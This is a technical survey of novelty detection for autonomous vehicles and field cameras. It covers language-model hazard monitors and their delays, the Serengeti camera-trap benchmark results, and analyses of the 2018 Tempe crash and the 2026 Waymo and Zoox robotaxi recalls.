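The full method misses far fewer dangerous situations and gives earlier warnings, but with five other cars, 41% of its alarms are false. Its mathematical guarantee applies to the long-run average and holds however the data change. With the settings used, at least about 80% of errors over 200 steps stay within the margin. The guarantee doesn't cover individual steps, so all the errors that exceed the margin could occur in the seconds after a deer appears.

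Lin and colleagues count the monitor's correct predictions rather than the collisions it prevents. They also assume that the monitor knows the position of every obstacle without error, which removes the main difficulty with novel objects. If the detector draws no box around a mattress, the monitor will predict that a path through it is safe. The method could work well with an obstacle detector that doesn't need class names, such as one based on LiDAR.

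### A fast check before a slow judgement

Large language models can often judge whether something unfamiliar is dangerous, but they take time to answer. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) therefore use one only after a quick check finds something unusual.

The quick check starts with an open-vocabulary detector, which lists the objects in view. A small language model turns the list into a vector, or embedding, and the monitor compares it with stored embeddings from ordinary operation. The monitor flags the scene if even the most similar stored embeddings differ from it by more than a threshold, which is set to accept 95% of ordinary scenes. A larger language model then chooses whether to continue or switch to one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing a drone in an open field.

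The vehicle must still be able to carry out these fallbacks when the answer arrives, so the controller plans a path to each one in advance. All the paths share the same first part, which lasts as long as the slowest expected answer takes to arrive. The vehicle usually slows down so that it can still reach every fallback. If it moves as its dynamics model predicts and the answer comes in time, it is certain to reach the chosen fallback.

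Sinha and colleagues compared three planners in 500 simulated drone flights, assuming that a language model could take up to 1.5 seconds to choose a fallback. A planner that began looking for a fallback only after detecting danger reached the chosen one in 15% of flights. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and the full method, which allowed for the delay, succeeded in 100%. This is rare closed-loop evidence that allowing for delay changes the outcome. However, reaching the chosen fallback counted as success even if the choice was poor, and the test did not include visual detection because the simulator supplied the unusual scenes as text.

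They also measured the stages on real hardware, a small computer suitable for a drone. The object detector took 25 milliseconds, the small embedding model 28 and the planner 23. Cloud queries averaged 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4, both of which wrote out their reasoning before answering. In one hardware trial, the quick check flagged a novel object, a keyboard on the ground, and the language model correctly decided that the drone could land as planned.

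In CARLA driving scenes, the quick check missed more unusual scenes than a slower one. These scenes included a stop sign on a billboard and a lorry carrying traffic lights, which are familiar objects in the wrong context. With a correct list of objects as input, the small embedding model detected 69% of these scenes at a false positive rate of 5%. A larger model, Mistral, detected 95% at the same rate but took 320 milliseconds on the drone computer.

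CLIP embeddings, which are computed directly from the image and need no list, caught 86% of the unusual scenes with 5% false positives when the stored ordinary scenes came from the same routes. When the stored scenes came only from other routes, the false positive rate rose to 57%, because ordinary scenes on unfamiliar streets also looked unusual. A vehicle entering a new district could face the same problem.

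#### Faster answers since 2024

Later systems try to shorten the slow stage or run it before an alarm occurs. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses the large models to identify possible fallback locations and kinds of danger during normal operation, when a few seconds' delay does no harm. After an alarm, the vehicle only has to compare embeddings of its surroundings with the prepared list of dangers.

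On data from a walking robot, this comparison reached an average accuracy of 90% across safe and unsafe scenes, against 87% for the best reasoning model queried on the spot. With two other embedding models, it reached only 73% and 66% on the same data. The model that did best on the robot data was the worst of the three on synthetic descriptions of scenes around a boat, so developers would have to test their choice of model for each application. The method also assumes a separate monitor has already raised the alarm, so it can't shorten the detection delay.

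*LSRE* (2025) uses a large vision-language model to train a small one in advance, and only the small one runs in the vehicle. For comparison, queries to a large model in the cloud took a median of 2.9 seconds, and one in 20 took longer than 3.7 seconds, so a designer has to plan for more than the typical delay.

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model that runs alongside the normal driving software. Storing the model's weights in four bits and speeding up its calculations cut the time per answer from about 25 seconds to 0.5 on a desktop graphics card. A different four-bit format reduced recall on video to 10.6%, so accuracy needs to be tested again after a model is sped up.

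Runwal and colleagues argue that taking half a second to answer is acceptable because unusual situations develop over seconds. That may hold for a vehicle slowly leaving its lane, but not for a deer jumping out from behind a parked van. In their video experiments, the model received one frame per second, in windows that started two seconds apart. Up to two seconds could therefore pass before something new appeared in any window, plus the half second for the answer.

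Models that fit in a vehicle can now be fairly accurate. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that a model with seven billion parameters detected 90.8% of unusual driving scenes after additional training. Speed varies more across systems. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that monitors that reason in language produce about one answer per second, and warns that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 survey of driving systems, reports response times of about 50 milliseconds for systems that react directly and 100 to 300 milliseconds for those that reason only about complex scenes.

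### Which delays fit into one second

The table converts these times into the distance travelled at 50 km/h, of which 14 m are available before the brakes must act.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Object list and small embedding model (Sinha and colleagues) | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Object list and large embedding model (Sinha and colleagues) | 0.35 s | 5 m |
| Vision-language model on a local computer (Runwal and colleagues) | 0.5 s | 7 m |
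| One-class network, alarm for rain (Cai and Koutsoukos) | 0.66 s | 9 m |
| VAE with N = 10, alarm for rain (Cai and Koutsoukos) | 0.93 s | 13 m |
| Vision-language model in the cloud (*LSRE*) | 2.9 s | 41 m |
| GPT-4 in the cloud (Sinha and colleagues) | 18.9 s | 262 m |

The rows for rain alarms include the time spent waiting for evidence, while the other rows include only computing time. The small embedding model therefore looks faster than it would be in use, because the object must first be large enough for the detector to list it. The rain alarms came from a camera running at 20 frames per second. If the monitor needed the same number of frames at 10 frames per second, its delay would double, and even the one-class network would take 1.3 seconds.

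A slow judgement can still be useful if the vehicle brakes gently while it waits. Suppose the quick check flags an object 0.3 seconds after it becomes visible at 30 m, and the language model takes another 1.5 seconds to confirm the danger. A vehicle that keeps its speed until then and then brakes fully hits the object at about 41 km/h. If it slows at 2 m/s² during the wait, it hits the object at 20 km/h, and at 3 m/s² it stops about a metre short.

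### The cost of braking for nothing

Gentle braking is acceptable only if false flags are rare enough. At 10 frames per second, a quick check that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary frames would raise a false flag every two seconds on average, if errors are independent. If each judgement takes 3.1 seconds, the vehicle would spend about 61% of its time waiting for an answer. A half-second judgement would reduce this to 20%. At CLIP's false positive rate of 57% on unfamiliar routes, a vehicle using the slower model would wait almost constantly. Real errors come in clusters, so the vehicle would probably drive normally on some streets and very slowly on others.

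The language model also makes mistakes. In a text-based test with an air taxi, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones. At the 10% rate, the 1,800 false flags an hour from a quick check with a 5% false-alarm rate would lead to up to 180 unnecessary fallbacks an hour. Waiting for answers and repeated flags for the same object would lower that number.

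The harm from a false alarm depends on how hard the vehicle brakes. If it brakes to a stop from 50 km/h at 6 m/s², a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of 21 m to avoid a collision. If it slows at 2 m/s² for half a second and then continues at a steady speed, the gap shrinks by little more than a metre in those 1.5 seconds. A short, gentle slowdown is therefore a reasonable response to a single doubtful flag, while full braking needs stronger evidence, such as a LiDAR return from a solid object in the vehicle's path.

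Developers can also suppress false alarms by making the system wait before it brakes, but this leaves less time to brake. Such a delay contributed to the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

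## Tests on recordings from working cameras

Wildlife, traffic and planetary exploration cameras record whatever is in front of them, whereas a simulator shows only what somebody programmed into it. In the cameras' recordings, a new kind of object often appears together with a change in light, weather or viewpoint.

### New species in the Serengeti

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when its sensor detects motion. Snapshot Serengeti is a collection of more than seven million labelled images from 225 such cameras in Tanzania. Tematelewo selected 163,560 of these images to build a benchmark called Novel-SS, described in the doctoral dissertation *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2024). The benchmark treats ten kinds of animal as known, including zebra and wildebeest, and 15 others as novel, including buffalo and cheetah. Every training image shows one known species in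 daylight, with the animals either all standing or all moving.

Test images can differ from this in five ways. They may show a new species, several known species together, a new activity (eating or resting), a mixture of standing and moving animals, or new conditions (dawn or dusk, night, or digitally added fog or snow). The animals walked past the cameras by chance, but Tematelewo sorted the images afterwards so that each trial has at most one kind of novelty, which makes the stream tidier than a real camera's.

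A trial starts with 500 ordinary images and continues with 1,500 that may include novel ones. The system isn't given the starting point of the second part or the kind of novelty it may contain. In the second part, it receives images in batches of ten and, in these experiments, may request labels for five images per batch. It can learn from these labels before a final test on 1,000 images, 40% of them novel.

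The baseline system, DCA-SS, tries to detect the novelty, characterise it and accommodate it. An existing animal detector supplies the boxes, and a network computes logits for each box. Two of the novelty signals combine these logits in different orders. Suppose a box around a familiar animal has a logit of 9 for its own species and 1 for any other:

| Image | Highest logit of each box, averaged | Logits averaged over boxes, then the highest |
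|---|---|---|
| Two zebras | 9 | 9 |
| A zebra and a wildebeest | 9 | 5 |
| Two buffaloes, with no logit above 3 | 3 or less | 3 or less |

Both signals drop for an unfamiliar species, and the second also drops for a mixture of familiar ones. DCA-SS computes both signals for activities too. Another signal, which should react to light and weather, measures how improbable the image is under a density model of an early network layer. A regression model trained on a few examples of each kind of novelty turns the signals into a probability for each kind.

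DCA-SS starts requesting labels when a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects drift between the novelty scores of the latest 40 images and those of the first 300. Tematelewo set the test's threshold so that 10% of simulated trials without novelty would give a false alarm. After the alarm, DCA-SS requests labels for the five images in each batch that look most novel, and it updates the network once, at the end of the second part.

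The table compares DCA-SS to the same network without novelty handling. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The benchmark averages F1 over species, or over activities in the two activity trials.

| Trial | Label requests, out of 750 | AUROC for novel images | F1 on novel images, without / with DCA-SS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No novelty | 570 | – | – |
| New species | 720 | 0.83 | 0.05 / 0.07 |
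| Several known species | 735 | 0.96 | 0.46 / 0.60 |
| New activity | 735 | 0.71 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Several known activities | 0 | 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.70 |
| Dawn or dusk | 735 | 0.84 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Night | 740 | 1.00 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
| Snow | 735 | 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Fog | 745 | 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.78 |

The number of requests gives a rough detection delay, because the total falls by five for each batch before the alarm. In the new-species trial, the total was 30 short, so the alarm came after about 60 images. If 40% of the images were novel, as in the final test, about 24 of them showed a new species. In the trial without novelty, the system raised a false alarm after roughly 860 ordinary images.

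Some of the other delays look suspiciously short. The fog alarm came within ten images, when only about four of the 40 images in the window were foggy. The score barely separated foggy images from clear ones, so the alarm may have been partly luck. The AUROC of 0.00 for several known activities is also odd, since it would mean a perfectly reversed ranking. It may just mean that the alarm never came.

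The test would have difficulty detecting a rarer class. With windows of 300 and 40 images, it requires a gap of about 0.23, far more than a species that makes up 5% of the images can produce.

Recognising the new species afterwards was much harder than detecting the change. With 720 labelled images, F1 rose only from 0.05 to 0.07, which Tematelewo attributes to a complete failure on the rare species. Retraining the whole network on the old and new images together also generally did poorly. The dissertation suggests checking each drift alarm by requesting a few labels, which could have exposed both the false alarm and the missed change.

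### New animal or new view

An operator who learns only that something is new doesn't know how to respond. If it is a new species, the operator needs to label images of it and add a class. If the new images show zebras at night, the model should be trained on night images, but the class list can stay the same. If an elephant has knocked the camera sideways, straightening the camera may be enough.

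A wrong diagnosis can also change the label that the system gives an image. For images with new conditions, DCA-SS assumes that all the animals belong to one known species and sets the probability of a new species to zero. Suppose two buffaloes stand in view, and for each of them the network gives 50% to wildebeest, 10% to zebra and 40% to a new species. If the system is certain that only the light has changed, the probability of wildebeest becomes

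0.5² / (0.5² + 0.1²) = 96%

If the system is certain that the image contains a new species, it requires at least one of the animals to be new and allows at most one known species. The probability that a given animal is new then rises from 40% to 63%. In practice, the system weights its answers for each kind of novelty by the estimated probability of that kind, but a confident mistake in that estimate causes it to label buffaloes as wildebeest.

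Novel-SS doesn't include cameras at new sites or two kinds of novelty at once. At real sites, however, the mix of species and the backgrounds change together. For *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 camera traps for at least six months each and found that both shifted between successive periods, which usually lasted 30 days.

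Their study also shows that retraining a model to keep up with change can make it less accurate. BioCLIP 2, a network trained on a very wide range of species, averaged 75.8% accuracy on 20 of the cameras without any local training. After ordinary retraining on all the labelled images collected so far, its accuracy in the next period fell to 53.2%, with a drop at every site. Retraining that changed fewer of the network's parameters and compensated for the rarity of some species reached 82.2%. The main experiments assume that the operator already knows which species to expect, so they don't test the detection of new ones.

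Funk, Lynch and colleagues presented a toolkit for marine scientists in *Detecting Novel Objects and Anomalies in Marine Imagery using VIAME* (2024). They distinguish "target" novelties from "nuisance" novelties such as unusual lighting. Their method scores each bounding box by how far its features lie from those of the known classes, using a statistical model of extreme distances. The presentation includes a harbour image in which most objects got high novelty scores even when they belonged to known classes.

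Funk and colleagues also tested the method on satellite images with 18 classes left out of training. It reached an AUROC of 77%, compared with 65% for softmax confidence. Neither method found any of the eight helicopters or 18 railway tank cars, because the detector had drawn no boxes around them. The method relies on the detector to ignore irrelevant background, which reduces false flags but also causes it to miss new objects that look unlike anything in training.

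### Rocks, leaks and a missed person

Novelty detection is useful on planetary rovers because an unfamiliar rock may be worth a detour. *Don’t Blindly Trust Your CNN* (Howard, Barrett and Kunze, 2021) tested it on images from a desert rover trial, a nuclear decommissioning project and Mastcam, a camera on the Mars rover Curiosity.

For the first two datasets, their system finds candidate regions by grouping similar neighbouring pixels. This step needs no training, so an unknown object can get a box even if it resembles no known class. A separate small network for each known class then scores the region. Three novelty methods check the result:

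- A variational autoencoder rebuilds the region, and the system compares its loss with the losses seen in training.
- A distance measure checks how isolated the region is among the autoencoder's codes, with an adjustment for how densely the codes are packed.
- A correlation measure checks whether the class scores occur in a familiar combination. A region that scores high for two classes that rarely score high together should look suspicious.

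The system adds up the three results with weights learned from labelled examples. The table gives its precision and recall for novel regions:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 58% | 50% |
| Nuclear site | 66% | 5% |
| Mastcam | 47% | 22% |

Howard and colleagues counted a flag as correct if the system would otherwise have mislabeled the region, even when the region showed a known class. These figures therefore measure the prediction of mistakes as much as the detection of new classes. The test sets were small, with 60 desert images and 40 from the nuclear site. Combining the methods helped little. On the desert images, the correlation measure alone had a precision of 62%, though a lower recall of 38%.

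Two cars and a person appear in the examples, although neither kind of object was planned. The system flagged the cars as novel but missed the person. That would be a serious failure for a road vehicle, but Howard and colleagues preferred precision to recall because a rover wastes time and energy on every false find. Most images took about five seconds to process on a desktop computer, which may suit a slow rover, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 69 metres in that time.

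### Choosing which driving frames to keep

A test vehicle can produce up to 20 gigabits of raw data per second, or about nine terabytes an hour, most of it routine. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) therefore proposes filtering the data on board to keep segments that are novel, uncertain or critical, which reduces storage, transmission and labelling. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) distinguishes triggers applied to each piece of data by itself from criteria that depend on the dataset collected so far.

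A method from Karlsruhe belongs to the second group. Reis, Ransiek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording*, crop each object of interest from the frame, shrink it to 64 × 64 pixels and convert it into 2,560 features. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the objects recorded so far. If the score exceeds a threshold, the recorder keeps the frame and updates the mean and covariance. For a mean μ of N earlier objects and a new object z, the update is

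μ_new = (Nμ + z) / (N + 1)

The recorder works without storing earlier objects, so its computing time stays constant. Reis and colleagues report a speed of 32 frames per second on a desktop computer, even with 64 new objects in every frame.

"Novel" here means different from what the recorder has already saved. Once it has saved enough examples of mattresses, it should start discarding new ones, which is sensible for building a training set. But if nobody has retrained a vehicle's detector, the vehicle must still avoid mattresses, however many examples the recorder has saved.

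Reis and colleagues tested the method on 8,164 photographs of German traffic signs, which they shuffled and copied up to 16 times to simulate repetition. Discarding 10% of the uncopied images raised the accuracy of a small sign classifier from 42% to 44%. With eight copies of each image, accuracy held steady or improved even after the filter discarded over 90% of the stream, but this is weaker evidence for the filter because seven in eight images were exact duplicates. The filter also made the classes more balanced. The experiment didn't test whether the filter would save the first example of a new class, and it didn't use continuous video or a recorder in service.

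#### Novel objects or just another camera

A high novelty score on driving video may reflect the camera more than the scene. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) tried to rank clips so that people could review the most interesting first. They hid half of each image from a video network and trained a small second network to predict the full image's features. A large prediction error should indicate something unusual, such as reckless driving.

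The predictor was trained on nuScenes. In the first test, most of the interesting clips came from two other datasets and the routine ones came from nuScenes. Average precision was 0.89, against a chance level of 0.50. When both groups came from nuScenes, it fell to 0.29, against a chance level of 0.24. The novelty score mostly separated clips by dataset, with an AUROC of 0.965. A simple classifier trained with labels reached an average precision of 0.50 on the nuScenes-only test, so the features contained useful information that the novelty score didn't capture. A fleet operator using such a score might fill its storage with footage of ordinary traffic from a new camera model.

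#### A tolerant use

Even a weak score can be useful for collecting data, because a fleet gets many chances. Suppose its vehicles meet a new type of delivery robot 30 times in a week, and the recorder has a 10% chance of saving each encounter. If the chances are independent, it saves at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

The operator can then label the robot and retrain the detector. It hardly matters whether the first saved frame reaches the office after an hour or a week. But a vehicle that relied on the same score for braking would fail to detect 27 of the 30 robots on average.

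A recorder can also tolerate many false flags. If one saved frame in 100 shows something new and a person needs five seconds to check each frame, the reviewer spends about eight minutes per find. A vehicle that braked for all 100 would be unusable. A recorder's success is therefore little evidence that the same score could warn a vehicle in time, and the recorder's delay may not even have been measured.

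### Unseen objects and unchanged journeys

Recordings can only test a monitor on the novel objects that annotators noticed. Suppose 100 novel objects appear in a recording and annotators label 80 of them. If the monitor flags 60 of the labelled objects and five of the 20 unlabelled ones, its measured recall is 75%, its true recall is 65%, and the five unlabelled objects it correctly flagged are counted as false alarms.

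Data cleaning can hide objects that a detector missed. For Novel-SS images with one species, Tematelewo accepted the animal detector's count as the truth, although the dissertation shows examples of animals that the detector missed. Jeon and colleagues kept only images with at least one detection above 80% confidence. Both choices give cleaner labels, but they favour animals that an existing detector can find. A selective driving recorder makes the problem worse by deleting the frames it classifies as ordinary, including any that contain novel objects it missed. The operator could estimate the number of missed objects by keeping a random sample of the rejected frames.

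A recording also cannot show how the vehicle would have acted on a flag. If the vehicle had slowed down, the camera would have filmed different frames, and other road users might have reacted. The original driver's behaviour can make a monitor look faster than it is. Suppose a driver has seen a mattress and slowed from 50 to 25 km/h by the time it is 30 metres away. At 10 frames per second, the camera records about 43 frames before reaching the mattress. At 50 km/h it would record only 22, so a monitor that needs 25 frames to flag the mattress would pass the test on the recording but fail in a vehicle still travelling at 50 km/h.

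## Crash investigations and robotaxi recalls

Accident reports and recall filings describe what real vehicles did, whereas a recording can't show how a vehicle would have acted on a flag. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents, can obtain the vehicle's data, and publishes its reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes the reports that companies file when they find a safety defect. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update or a limit on where and when the cars may drive, because the company owns the cars and can change them remotely.

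Companies rarely publish the class lists of their detectors, so outsiders mostly have to infer from the vehicle's behavior whether an object was novel to the system.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and had street lighting. The car had radar, LiDAR and a camera, and an operator sat behind the wheel.

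The system tracked her from 5.6 seconds before impact but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the NTSB finding quoted in Bus and Motorcoach News. The later steps in the table come from *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article, and from Smart Cities Dive.

| Time before impact | State of the driving system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | First detection |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | Several changes of label, each of which reset the tracking |
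| 1.5 s | Object partly in the car's lane and supposedly stationary; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Collision recognised as imminent, after a change of label to moving bicycle |
| 0.2 s | Alert to the operator that a gradual slowdown had begun |

The accounts differ on the labels. Smart Cities Dive lists "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other", but "pedestrian" conflicts with the NTSB's wording.

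Each new label erased the object's tracking history, which did more damage than any single wrong label because a tracker needs past positions to estimate speed. If each measured position is off by about 0.2 metres, two positions taken 0.1 seconds apart give a speed with an error of 2.8 m/s, twice a normal walking pace. Two positions taken a second apart reduce the error to 0.28 m/s, which is small enough to tell a walking person from a parked object.

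By the braking formula used for the simulations, a car at 40 mph that decelerates at 6 m/s² must start braking about 1.5 seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle to stop in time. The system therefore had roughly four seconds after the first detection to start braking and still stop the car. It recognised the emergency 0.3 seconds too late to stop, but full braking at that moment would have cut the impact speed from 40 mph to about 18 mph.

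The car did not brake fully. *Blind Spot* explains that Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because both were known to behave erratically. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's computer drove the car. The software waited one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator, who was the last safeguard, was watching a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019).

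In this report's terms, the woman struck in the Tempe crash was a rare example of known classes, although the crash is often cited as a case of a car meeting something it had never learned. Pedestrians and bicycles are among the most basic classes in driving, and the system did use the bicycle label, but its output was unstable. She had features of both classes because she was pushing a bicycle, and she was crossing where the software did not expect pedestrians.

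A novelty monitor might have given Herzberg a high score. But the system already had the label "other" for objects it could not identify, and that label did not make the car slow down. Another flag would have helped only if the planner had braked for unidentified objects near the lane. Keeping the object's tracking history each time its label changed would probably have helped more, and it requires no novelty detection. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its later software would, by the company's own estimate, have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

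### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

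According to Waymo, the system detected the water and recognized that the car might not be able to get through it, but failed to respond properly. An "unknown" flag would have given the planner less information than it already had.

Cameras and LiDAR cannot determine how deep standing water is, so the system could suspect a dangerous flood but not confirm it. Slowing down is sensible if the vehicle uses the extra time to resolve the doubt, for example by asking a remote operator. Here the car slowed and then drove in without resolving it. A rule that stops the car unless the hazard is ruled out would have prevented this, but would also cause some needless stops in front of shallow puddles. Waymo does not say when or from how far away the car detected the water, so the vehicle's reaction time is unknown.

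On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. These restrictions narrow the operational design domain and require no retraining. They were apparently not enough, because Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after robotaxis entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing that remedy.

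### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's next recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo also mentions "other events", so 13 is a minimum.

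Waymo attributes the cases to software that failed to recognise the construction zone and/or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first is a failure of perception and the second a failure of planning, and the filing does not specify which cases involved which. Elliot Slade, a passenger who rode through a construction zone in May, told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that there were signs and lights and that the car sped up, but his account doesn't settle which failure occurred.

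Waymo's detectors almost certainly have classes for everyday objects like cones and closure signs. But the arrangement of the cones shows that a lane is closed, so a monitor that scores each object separately could correctly classify every cone as familiar while the car drove between two of them. The language-model monitors tested in simulation address this kind of error more directly because they evaluate the scene as a whole.

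Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix cases until it put operational measures in place, and restricted it again on 19 May. It updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be inside one. Waymo says it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives July.

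The problem returned in the autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall documents, describes eight robotaxis that failed between 1 October and 6 November to correctly identify lane closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo narrowed its operations on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off area on 9 November.

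California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars in a construction zone and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates these incidents to 5 and 6 November, so the three cars may not be the ones Waymo lists for 9 November. The patrol vehicles are another example of familiar objects in an unfamiliar role, since a detector could label each one correctly and still miss that together they formed a moving barrier.

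Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the United States and filed a new recall on 19 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles.

### Smoke at a fire scene

Of the three hazards behind the spring and summer recalls, smoke presents the closest case to a failure to detect something unfamiliar. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Zoox writes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker. First responders had not yet put out any cones. They later used them to block two of the three through-lanes. The recall covers all 105 of Zoox's robotaxis on public roads.

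Zoox describes the defect as software that may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Smoke, like fog, is a condition more than an object class. The whole-image monitors that researchers tested on simulated fog might have reacted to it, but Zoox doesn't mention such a monitor. Smoke also wasn't entirely new to the software, since Zoox says the update improves an existing capability.

The hard braking suggests that the car detected some danger late. The filing does not identify the trigger, which could have been the smoke itself or a vehicle that became visible inside it. A monitor for smoke and a monitor for unknown objects would have had to react at different moments, and the published account has too little detail to compare them.

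In the week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US vehicle safety official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### Chains, towed vehicles and a hidden police officer

An older recall more likely involved a problem with unusual objects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more from 2024. None caused an injury.

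A chain across a driveway could be missing from the class list, but it is also hard to sense. A thin horizontal chain can fall between two laser beams, like the brick in the earlier LiDAR example, and no novelty score can flag an object that is absent from the sensor data. Waymo blames either how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, so it is unclear how many of the 16 cars detected anything.

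Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo has also issued recalls over poles and over wrong predictions of a towed vehicle's movement. A towed vehicle is a familiar object that moves in an unfamiliar way, so a monitor that checks only appearance may not flag it.

The second recall of 19 November 2026 has more in common with the Tempe crash, because in both cases the software lost information it had already collected. A police officer directing traffic signalled by hand for a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May. The car had correctly recognised the signal,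 but the software did not retain it while the officer was out of sight.

Even a well-known class, such as school buses, can cause repeated failures. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo admits that cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus with flashing lights set off again too early. The company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

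### Delay across a fleet

A vehicle that detects a hazard too late cannot stop in time. The longer it takes to restrict or update the fleet after the first incident, the more vehicles can encounter the same hazard before the change. The table gives the dates for the recalls whose first incident can be dated at least roughly.

| Hazard | First listed incident | First restriction | Recall filed | Software update complete |
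|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | 4 Dec 2022 | None reported | 12 May 2025 | 26 Dec 2024 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 or later | 17 Jun 2026 | 29 Jun 2026 |
| Flooded roads | 20 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 6 May 2026 | In development when filed |
| Officers' hand signals | 8 May 2026 | None reported | 19 Nov 2026 | 6 Nov 2026 |
| Heavy smoke | 20 Jun 2026 | By 8 Jul 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | About 17 Jul 2026 |
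| Closed freeway lanes | 1 Oct 2026 or later | 6 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | In development when filed |

Completed updates took about four weeks for smoke, 11 weeks for construction zones, 26 weeks for hand signals and more than two years for chains and gates. The date for smoke relies on The Star's *Zoox recalls robotaxis after incident at smoky scene of fire* (2026), which describes the update as released in a document published on 17 July. A company may file a recall after it has fixed the fault, so the recall date can mislead. The recall for chains and gates came more than four months after the fix, and NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that the law requires a recall even when the fault has already been fixed.

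In Tempe, the system recognized an emergency 4.4 seconds after it first detected the pedestrian. A fleet operator has far longer to recognize a new hazard, but a fleet also meets rare hazards far more often than one car does. If one car would meet a certain hazard once in ten years, Waymo's 3,871 cars would meet it about once a day, and Zoox's 105 about once every five weeks. Waymo's engineers would get their first example sooner, but about ten Waymo cars would meet the hazard during nine days without a restriction.

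The cars in a fleet also tend to fail together, because they run the same software. Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. A closed lane stays closed for hours, and every car sent along that road can make the same mistake. Removing the road from the other cars' maps within minutes of the first car's entry might have prevented some of the later entries. Waymo does not report the times of day, so it is unknown how many.

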